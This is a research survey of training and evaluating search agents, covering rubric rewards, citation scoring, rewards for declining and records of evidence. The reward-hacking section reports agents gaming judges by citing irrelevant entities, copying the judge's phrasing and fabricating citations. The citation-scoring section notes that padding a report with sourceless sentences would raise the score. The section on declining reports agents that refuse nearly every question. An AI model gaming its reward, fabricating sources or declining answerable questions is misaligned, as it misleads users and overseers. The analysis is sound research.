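A rubric can't reward an agent for finding something that the rubric's author didn't know about. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects the evidence before writing the question and rubric. A model retrieves documents on a topic, divides the topic into narrower questions and retrieves documents for each. It repeats this to a depth of three, which produces an evidence tree with about 55 nodes. The model then works back up from the narrowest questions, combining a selection of them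 into one research question and a rubric with about seven criteria. A second model checks and usually revises the result.

To test the rubrics, Zhu, Wei and colleagues made a false version of each of 750 reports by changing three to five facts, such as names and dates. Rubrics from evidence trees scored the original higher in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model wrote from the question and a search.

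The rubric accounts for half the reward in training and the citation score for a fifth. The rest covers format (a fifth) and the number of tool calls (a tenth). To score citations, a judge first rates every claim for recall and precision:

claim score = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

Recall is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Precision is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 otherwise. If a claim needs a citation but has none, its recall is 0. These invented sentences show how the scoring works:

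| Sentence | Recall | Precision | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main span is 210 metres. (Its source gives this figure.) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bridge opened in May 1932 and cost £80,000. (Its source gives the date and most of the claim, but not the cost.) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Engineers strengthened it in 1954. (No source) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The next section covers the design. (No source needed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

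This scoring penalises missing citations, whereas QUEST's s_fact does so only when there are no citations at all. But the last sentence raises the average from 0.56 to 0.67 even though it adds no information about the bridge, so an agent could improve its score by adding sentences that need no source. This is also an inference from the formula.

The average claim score makes up 60% of the citation reward. The other 40% depends mostly on whether the agent retrieved the sources it cites, with some points for citing at least six sources and spreading them evenly through the report. The points for number and spread don't measure whether the sources support the claims, but they add at most 0.024 to a total reward of 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) describes a reward with the same 60/40 split, in which the 40% depends only on whether the agent retrieved what it cites.

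Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested the agent on a benchmark of scientific questions, using the benchmark's own scoring instead of the training reward:

| Version | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, before training | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After imitating 200 examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After 75 steps of reinforcement learning | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| After 140 steps | 91.5% | 72.2% |

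Most of the improvement came from 200 examples, which took about 3 GPU hours, compared with 750 for reinforcement learning. Longer training doesn't necessarily improve citations. In the same table, DR Tulu, another agent built on Qwen3-8B, raised its rubric score from 84.8% to 89.6% between 1,000 and 1,900 training steps, but its citation precision and recall each fell by about two points.

### Teaching agents to decline

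If an agent scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, it loses nothing by guessing. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with this scoring, then tested it on questions after removing the passages that gave the answers. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, it declined only 3% to 14%, depending on the run.

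Giving a model a small reward for declining to answer can teach it to decline almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 0.05 for declining and 1 for a correct answer. When the model had no example searches to imitate first, it declined 99.9% of questions and got none right, because declining is much easier to learn than searching.

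Their method, AWA-RL, gives a larger reward for declining questions that the model has found difficult:

reward for declining = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the model's success rate on the question before this training, and γ is a setting that makes the model more willing to answer when set lower. With γ at 0.2, declining earns 0.13 if the model's success rate is 50%, and 0.45 if it is 5%. The system also adjusts these rewards if the model declines too often or too rarely. In a model first trained by imitation, AWA-RL raised the share of attempted questions answered correctly from 55.9% to 66.2%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

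This reward depends on how difficult the question was in the past, not on what the current search found. EchoSpec's reward takes the evidence into account:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, after retrieving the passage that establishes it | 1 |
| Declining when the evidence is missing | 1 |
| Correct answer without that passage | 0.25 |
| Declining when the evidence is available | 0 |
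| Wrong answer | −λ |

Suppose the agent has found the right passage and its answer has a probability p of being correct. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average and declining earns 0, so answering is better if:

p > λ / (1 + λ)

Yang and colleagues set the penalty λ to 0.1, so the agent should answer if it has more than about a 9% chance of being right. A penalty of 1 would raise the threshold to 50%.

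The trained agent declined 37.6% of questions with missing evidence, compared with 1.4% for an agent trained on correct answers alone. But it also declined 27.8% of questions whose evidence was available. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, since the agent often failed to find the evidence, but it was only slightly better than chance at declining the right questions. Its resistance to false claims improved much more. When Yang and colleagues added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to the collection, the trained agent replaced 28.9% of its previously correct answers with the false one, compared with 67.7% for the other agent.

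They also tested the released AWA-RL model with its own prompt, and it did not decline any of the questions with missing evidence. The questions or the search setup could explain why this result differs from the earlier ones, but the difference suggests that a habit of declining may not carry over to new conditions. Both studies used short questions and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so neither shows whether an agent would learn to admit a gap in a long report.

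### Do agents learn to please the judge?

Training against a model judge can teach an agent to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias might favour long answers, flattery or claims that the answer is good. Reward hacking occurs when training increases the bias term instead of the quality.

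The clearest example in a search agent comes from Zhang, Lv and colleagues. When they stopped requiring supported facts to connect to the answer, the agent learned to name people and things that fitted individual clues but had nothing to do with its answer. Its accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. They also counted at most 20 cited pages per answer, to prevent the agent from raising its score by citing everything it found.

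*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a subtler case in an agent that looks for defects and revises its own instructions. The agent raised its score by adopting the judge's phrasing, but its precision in finding defects didn't change.

Fake citations may have a similar cause. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to ordinary language models, not research agents, at different stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before the models were trained to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, and 56.7% afterwards. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the later versions. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on features such as the number of citations, but not on whether the sources existed. It scored the later versions' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

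Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because a model that has learned to follow instructions might invent sources just to give the user what they asked for. To settle the question, researchers would have to change the reward during training and measure whether fabrication changes with it.

Checking the judge against people helps, but a small check can mislead. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge matched human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Zhang, Lv and colleagues found that their judge assessed 95.1% of 164 facts correctly, but these facts came from only 10 searches. The searches were also run by a version of the agent that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so the agent had had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. Repeating the check on the final agent's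 answers would show whether the judge was still as accurate.

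## Does an explicit record of evidence make answers more reliable?

Agents with an evidence record often score better than agents without one, but the record is rarely the only difference between them. An agent with a record may also read less text at once, work from better extracts, have labels that separate sound claims from doubtful ones, choose its searches better, or do more work. Suppose an agent with a record gives the right opening year for the Ashmere Bridge and an agent without one gets it wrong. If the first ran twenty searches and the second ran five, the extra searches, rather than the record, may explain the difference. The most useful experiments change one of these things and hold the others fixed.

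### A test on scientific claims

*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* describes ProClaim, an agent that checks scientific claims against published papers. Its developers designed it so that they could change its record of evidence, or its rule for ending a search, without changing the rest of the agent.

The 718 claims come from five databases that experts maintain. One claim is that a protein called CSK directly activates another called SRC. Another is that TOI-2267 d is a planet orbiting the star TOI-2267 B. The experts' decisions determine the correct verdict, "support" or "refute". For example, a claim about a planet is supported if NASA's archive lists the planet as confirmed, and refuted if later work showed that it wasn't a planet. An agent may also answer "uncertain". Agreement is the share of all claims on which the agent's verdict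 matches the experts', so answering "uncertain" always lowers it.

One source is rarely enough to settle these claims. On the 406 claims about proteins and cell signalling, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts 60.3% of the time when it read a single abstract from the experts' own references, and 52.2% of the time when it read five abstracts from a search.

ProClaim keeps its record in a file outside the context window. Each fact in the file has a link to its paper and a label for its stance: it supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The agent writes short programs to read and update the file, so nothing rewords the stored facts as the search goes on. Each round of searching follows the same formula:

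sₜ₊₁ = U(sₜ, R(c, sₜ))

Here c is the claim and sₜ is the record after round t. R retrieves papers based on the claim and the current record, and U adds the facts from those papers to the record. A separate judge then scores, from 0 to 1, whether the record contains enough evidence. The agent stops when the score reaches 0.8 or after four checks.

### More verdicts, but not fewer mistakes

The main comparisons use 200 claims, 40 from each database, and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. One compares ProClaim with two agents that had no explicit record of evidence. Both agents had ProClaim's search tools and its breakdown of each claim into smaller ones, could take up to 20 steps, and kept everything they read in context. One also received facts extracted from papers by the small model that ProClaim uses for this. Agreement was 77% for ProClaim, 63% for the agent with the extracted facts and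 60% for the agent without them.

In another comparison, the developers gave Sonnet the papers that ProClaim had found, in a single prompt but in different forms. Agreement was 65% when the prompt contained the abstracts, 70% when it contained full texts where available, and 77% when it contained the extracted facts.

The published percentages imply these counts, in which "wrong" includes any missing answers:

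| What Sonnet worked from | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own memory | 71 | 118 | 11 |
| ProClaim's papers, as abstracts | 130 | 46 | 24 |
| ProClaim's papers, as full text | 139 | 29 | 32 |
| ProClaim's papers, as extracted facts | 153 | 18 | 29 |
| ProClaim's papers, as facts and abstracts | 152 | 17 | 31 |
| Its own search, no record | 119 | 69 | 12 |
| Its own search, extracted facts but no record | 126 | 62 | 12 |
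| ProClaim | 154 | 21 | 25 |

ProClaim's higher agreement came from giving more verdicts. It gave 48 more than the agent with neither a record nor extracted facts, of which 35 were right and 13 were wrong. ProClaim's verdicts were right 86% of the time, compared with 91% for both agents without a record. These rates aren't quite comparable, because the agents without a record probably declined the harder claims.

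Whether ProClaim is more reliable therefore depends on how harmful a wrong verdict is. If each right verdict adds one point and each wrong one subtracts λ points, ProClaim scores 154 − 25λ and the agent with neither a record nor extracted facts scores 119 − 12λ. ProClaim scores higher than that agent if λ is below about 2.7, and higher than the agent with extracted facts if λ is below about 2.2. A biologist choosing which protein interactions to test next might accept more mistakes in exchange for more right verdicts, but a doctor checking whether two drugs are safe together might not.

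The results also varied by subject. On cell signalling, ProClaim gave more right verdicts than the agent with neither a record nor extracted facts (38 against 30) and fewer wrong ones (1 against 4). On planets, it gave more right verdicts (29 against 17) but also more wrong ones (9 against 3).

### What in the record helped?

Shorter input can't fully explain ProClaim's higher agreement, because Sonnet did worse with abstracts than with the much longer full papers. Agreement was highest with the extracted facts, which suggests that the choice of text matters more than the amount. ProClaim extracted the facts from full texts where it could get them, so the fairest comparison is 77% with the facts against 70% with full papers.

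Better extraction doesn't explain everything either. Giving extracted facts to the agent without a record raised its agreement by only about 3 points. Sonnet did slightly better than that agent when it read only the abstracts of the papers ProClaim found, in one prompt, and better still with the full texts. ProClaim may have found more useful papers, or the other agent's long search history may have made its answers worse. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the agents without a record chose their own papers.

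Once the record was complete, it didn't seem to matter whether the agent that built it also gave the verdict. Sonnet got 153 claims right when it read only the final facts, and ProClaim got 154.

The experiment doesn't show whether the stance labels helped, because no version kept the facts and removed the labels. PaperQA2 is a rough comparison, because it also stores evidence outside the context window but scores passages only for relevance. On all 718 claims, its agreement works out at about 66%, compared with 64% for a plain search agent and 73% for ProClaim. But PaperQA2 differs from ProClaim in several other ways, including its stopping rule.

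### Knowing when to stop

A record can also help an agent judge whether it has enough evidence. ProClaim's usual judge is a small neural network that reads ten numbers summarising the record, such as how closely the papers match the claim and whether their text seems to support or contradict it. The developers trained it on a separate set of claims and compared it with six other ways of deciding when to stop. ProClaim kept its record in every case:

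| Stopping rule | Right | Declined | Wrong | Average number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use all four rounds | 130 | 37 | 33 | 3.1 |
| Judge that always says to continue | 137 | 33 | 30 | 2.9 |
| Judge that gives random scores | 139 | 34 | 27 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as judge | 136 | 39 | 25 | 2.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 145 | 29 | 26 | 2.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 151 | 21 | 28 | 2.3 |
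| Trained judge | 154 | 21 | 25 | 2.7 |

The trained judge reached 77% agreement, compared with 65% for the instruction to use all four rounds. Wrong verdicts and refusals both fell. The trained judge and Sonnet scored too closely to tell apart with 200 claims, but the trained judge is far smaller.

The instruction to use all four rounds is a weak baseline, because even random scores did better. With that instruction, 20 of the 33 wrong verdicts were on nuclear physics claims, most of which are true. ProClaim's instructions allow it to answer "refute" if a thorough search finds nothing to support a claim. Longer unsuccessful searches may therefore have led it to refute some true claims that it would otherwise have been uncertain about.

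With that instruction, ProClaim reached 65% agreement, barely above the 63% of the agent that had extracted facts but no record, and made almost three times as many mistakes. Keeping a record may therefore add little unless the agent also has a good way to decide when the record is complete.

### Where general-purpose agents did better

The developers also ran ProClaim on all 718 claims against two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. All three used Sonnet and the same tools for finding papers. The table gives each agent's agreement, with the share of claims it declined in brackets:

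| Subject of the claims | Claims | ProClaim | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions | 101 | 80% (12%) | 83% (4%) | 86% (4%) |
| Cell signalling | 305 | 78% (5%) | 74% (5%) | 74% (3%) |
| Gene regulation | 125 | 72% (14%) | 82% (10%) | 79% (10%) |
| Nuclear physics | 85 | 52% (36%) | 22% (65%) | 19% (59%) |
| Planets | 102 | 66% (14%) | 55% (33%) | 57% (28%) |
| All | 718 | 73% | 68% | 68% |

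Claude Code and Codex did better than ProClaim on protein interactions and gene regulation, although neither was built around a record of facts and stances. ProClaim's overall lead depends heavily on the 85 nuclear physics claims. Without them, it would have about 75% agreement and the other two about 74%.

Nuclear physics is also an odd test, because 77 of its 85 claims are true. A program that always answered "support" would have scored 91%, far above all three agents. ProClaim's advantage there came largely from declining less often. It may be better at finding scattered evidence in a specialised field, but a proper test of this would need more false claims.

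### Does the writer benefit from labels?

Argus, which links evidence to the claims it supports or contradicts, provides a tighter test of how the record should look. Zhang and colleagues ran one set of searches and changed only what the Navigator read before writing its final answer. These are the shares of BrowseComp questions it answered correctly:

| What the Navigator read | Correct |
|---|---|
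| Evidence and claims as plain text, in the order it had extracted them | 69.3% |
| A graph of the same material, without marks for support or contradiction | 72.0% |
| The full graph, with those marks and a status for each claim | 74.5% |

On a benchmark of 1,266 questions, the full graph gave about 66 more correct answers than plain text. All three versions used the same searches, so extra searching or better pages can't explain the difference. Extraction can't explain it either, because the plain text also contained the findings that the Navigator had extracted.

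It is less clear how much the labels for support and contradiction contributed. The full graph also adds a more detailed status for each claim and a measure of how well the sources corroborate it, and any of these additions could account for the last 2.5 points. Adding only the labels to the simpler graph would show whether they help by themselves.

The 5.2-point gap between plain text and the full graph could overstate or understate the graph's value. Zhang and colleagues trained the Navigator to answer from full graphs, so the unfamiliar formats may have lowered the other versions' scores. But in all three versions, the Navigator had already used the full graph to choose its follow-up searches. Any benefit at that stage is part of every score, including the 69.3%, so the gap doesn't reflect it.

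### Does a record lead to better searches?

VeriTrace files its findings by concept and uses them to plan what to search for next. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of this process and measured the effect on reports for the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench. They kept the models, search tools, store of exact quotations and report-writing method the same.

The full system scored 52.6 for report quality, on a scale where 50 means as good as the reference report. The table gives the average change in score when they removed each part:

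| Part removed | Change in score | Searches compared with the full system | Reports finished within 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page scores and the search strategies based on them | −1.96 | 1.22 times as many | 86 of 100 |
| The main ways of reorganising the plan | −1.36 | 0.98 times | 96 of 100 |
| Interpretation of new findings, including the list of contradictions | −1.83 | 0.41 times | 99 of 99 |
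| Links between concepts | −1.20 | 1.14 times | 99 of 99 |
| All four | −2.81 | 0.54 times | 100 of 100 |

These losses are small but probably real, because the full system's score varied by only about 0.3 points across three runs. Without the page scores, the agent searched more and wrote worse reports. It could detect that information was missing, but had no signal for whether to search a different topic or look for a more credible source.

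The result for interpreting findings is harder to explain. Without the graph manager to sort new findings, the agent added them as text to what it already had. It also ran fewer than half as many searches, because it no longer kept track of which criteria its findings had met. The reports may have suffered because the record was disorganised, because the agent read too little, or both. Giving this version the same number of searches as the full system would help separate these two causes.

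The benefit was largest when the original plan turned out to be wrong. On about ten questions, the full system substantially reorganised its plan in at least two of three runs. Removing the interpretation of findings lowered scores on these questions by 4.87 points, and removing the main ways of reorganising the plan lowered them by 4.61. On questions where the full system never reorganised its plan, the losses were 1.20 and 0.92 points.

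This experiment tests whether an agent benefits from using its record to plan, not the effect of having a record, because the stored quotations and their sources stayed in place throughout. Abaskohi and colleagues found a similar distinction with DeepRewind, where logging contradictions changed almost nothing until the system also blocked the agent from accepting contested claims.

### Why did QUEST score higher without its record?

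QUEST's own results seem to count against keeping a record. Xie and colleagues report two scores for QUEST-35B on each of two benchmarks. The default score appears to come from using the condenser and its record of claims, while the other comes from discard-all, which deletes the whole history and starts again from the question.

| Benchmark | Default | Discard-all |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 45.5% | 64.6% |
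| BrowseComp-Plus, a version with a fixed collection of documents | 61.0% | 69.5% |

Xie and colleagues tested discard-all on the full test sets but ran some of their other experiments on random samples of 130 questions. They don't say which they used for the default scores. No whole number of right answers out of 130 rounds to 45.5% or 61.0%, whereas 576 out of 1,266 and 506 out of 830 do. Assuming that each score comes from a single run, the default was probably also tested on the full sets, and therefore on the same questions as discard-all.

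It is less clear whether they had the same search budget, because Xie and colleagues give no matching counts of searches or tokens for the two methods. This matters because discard-all gives an agent several fresh attempts. Suppose each attempt has a probability *q* of finding the answer, and the agent keeps going whenever it fails. After *n* attempts:

probability of success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.3, three attempts raise the chance of success from 30% to 66%. Extra attempts could explain part of discard-all's lead.

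Discard-all also removes any wrong guess from the agent's record, which matters most for questions with one short answer, like those in BrowseComp.

By contrast, when Xia and colleagues tested GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, summaries did slightly better than keeping only the latest tool result. But their summaries didn't sort claims by trust, and they used a different model, so the result doesn't show how QUEST's record would perform under the same conditions.

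Scores for context-management methods are also hard to compare across papers. Xie and colleagues tried to reproduce the BrowseComp score that the developers of Qwen3.5, QUEST's base model, had reported using their own context-management method. They followed the published description but got lower scores, and they suspect that undisclosed details, such as the prompts or the handling of blocked websites, explain the gap.

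Even a fair comparison of the condenser with discard-all would test the record as a whole, not the benefit of sorting claims into trusted, untrusted and uncertain lists. That benefit remains unmeasured. In their controlled experiments, Xie and colleagues vary the training stages and model size, but they don't compare the three lists with an ordinary summary or with a single list of the same claims.

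### How much comes from extra computation?

Systems that keep records of evidence often also use more computation. ProClaim used several times as much as the systems it beat, which its developers list among the study's limitations. With Argus, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 55.0% to 86.2% by replacing one Searcher working alone with 64 Searchers and a Navigator. The Searchers' token use rose from 0.4 million to 25.6 million per question.

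More searching doesn't always help by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried running eight independent searches, then either taking the most common answer or having a model combine the results. They did this with three different models running the searches:

| Model running the searches | One search | Most common of eight answers | A model combines eight searches | Argus, starting with one search | Argus, starting with eight |
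|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus's own Searcher | 55.0% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 62.2% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max | 64.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 70.2% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

Without the graph, seven extra searches added at most 1.5 points with Argus's own Searcher. With the other two models, taking the most common answer was worse than searching once. Independent searches often find the same pages, so they can lead to the same mistakes.

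Argus, starting with eight searches, scored 18 points higher than a model that combined eight searches by the same Searcher. Judging by the comparison of plain text with the full graph, at most 5.2 of those points come from the form in which the Navigator reads the evidence. The other 13 or so probably come from the follow-up searches and from how the Navigator extracts findings as it goes. Both depend on the graph to some extent, because the Navigator uses it to decide which gaps to fill. But follow-up searches also use more compute, and a simpler agent that used as much compute to check its answer might achieve some of the same gain.

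### A right answer can still have a bad citation

Most of these experiments measured whether the agent reached the right answer, not whether its sources supported it. The ProClaim comparisons counted correct verdicts, and the Argus and QUEST comparisons counted correct final answers. VeriTrace's tests of individual components measured report quality. Zhao and colleagues report citation accuracy only for complete versions of the system.

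Answers supported by more evidence are not always more accurate. In *Chaining the Evidence*, three versions of one agent answered the same questions equally accurately, but some versions had more evidence for their answers.

This also limits what we can conclude from QUEST's scores. Discard-all deletes page addresses along with everything else, so it might make citations worse while making short answers better. Xie and colleagues also used the Mind2Web 2 benchmark, which checks citations as part of its grading. They report a score of 30.7% but give no discard-all result for comparison, either on this benchmark or on their two report-writing benchmarks.

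Better evidence on citations comes from experiments on the writing stage, such as Wu's tests of ClaimWriter and Hirsch and colleagues' tests of exact extracts in AI-Q. Both sets of results support keeping sources attached to claims, although the gain Hirsch and colleagues found was close to the margin of error. Neither Wu nor Hirsch and colleagues tested whether labelling those claims as trusted, untrusted or uncertain helps.
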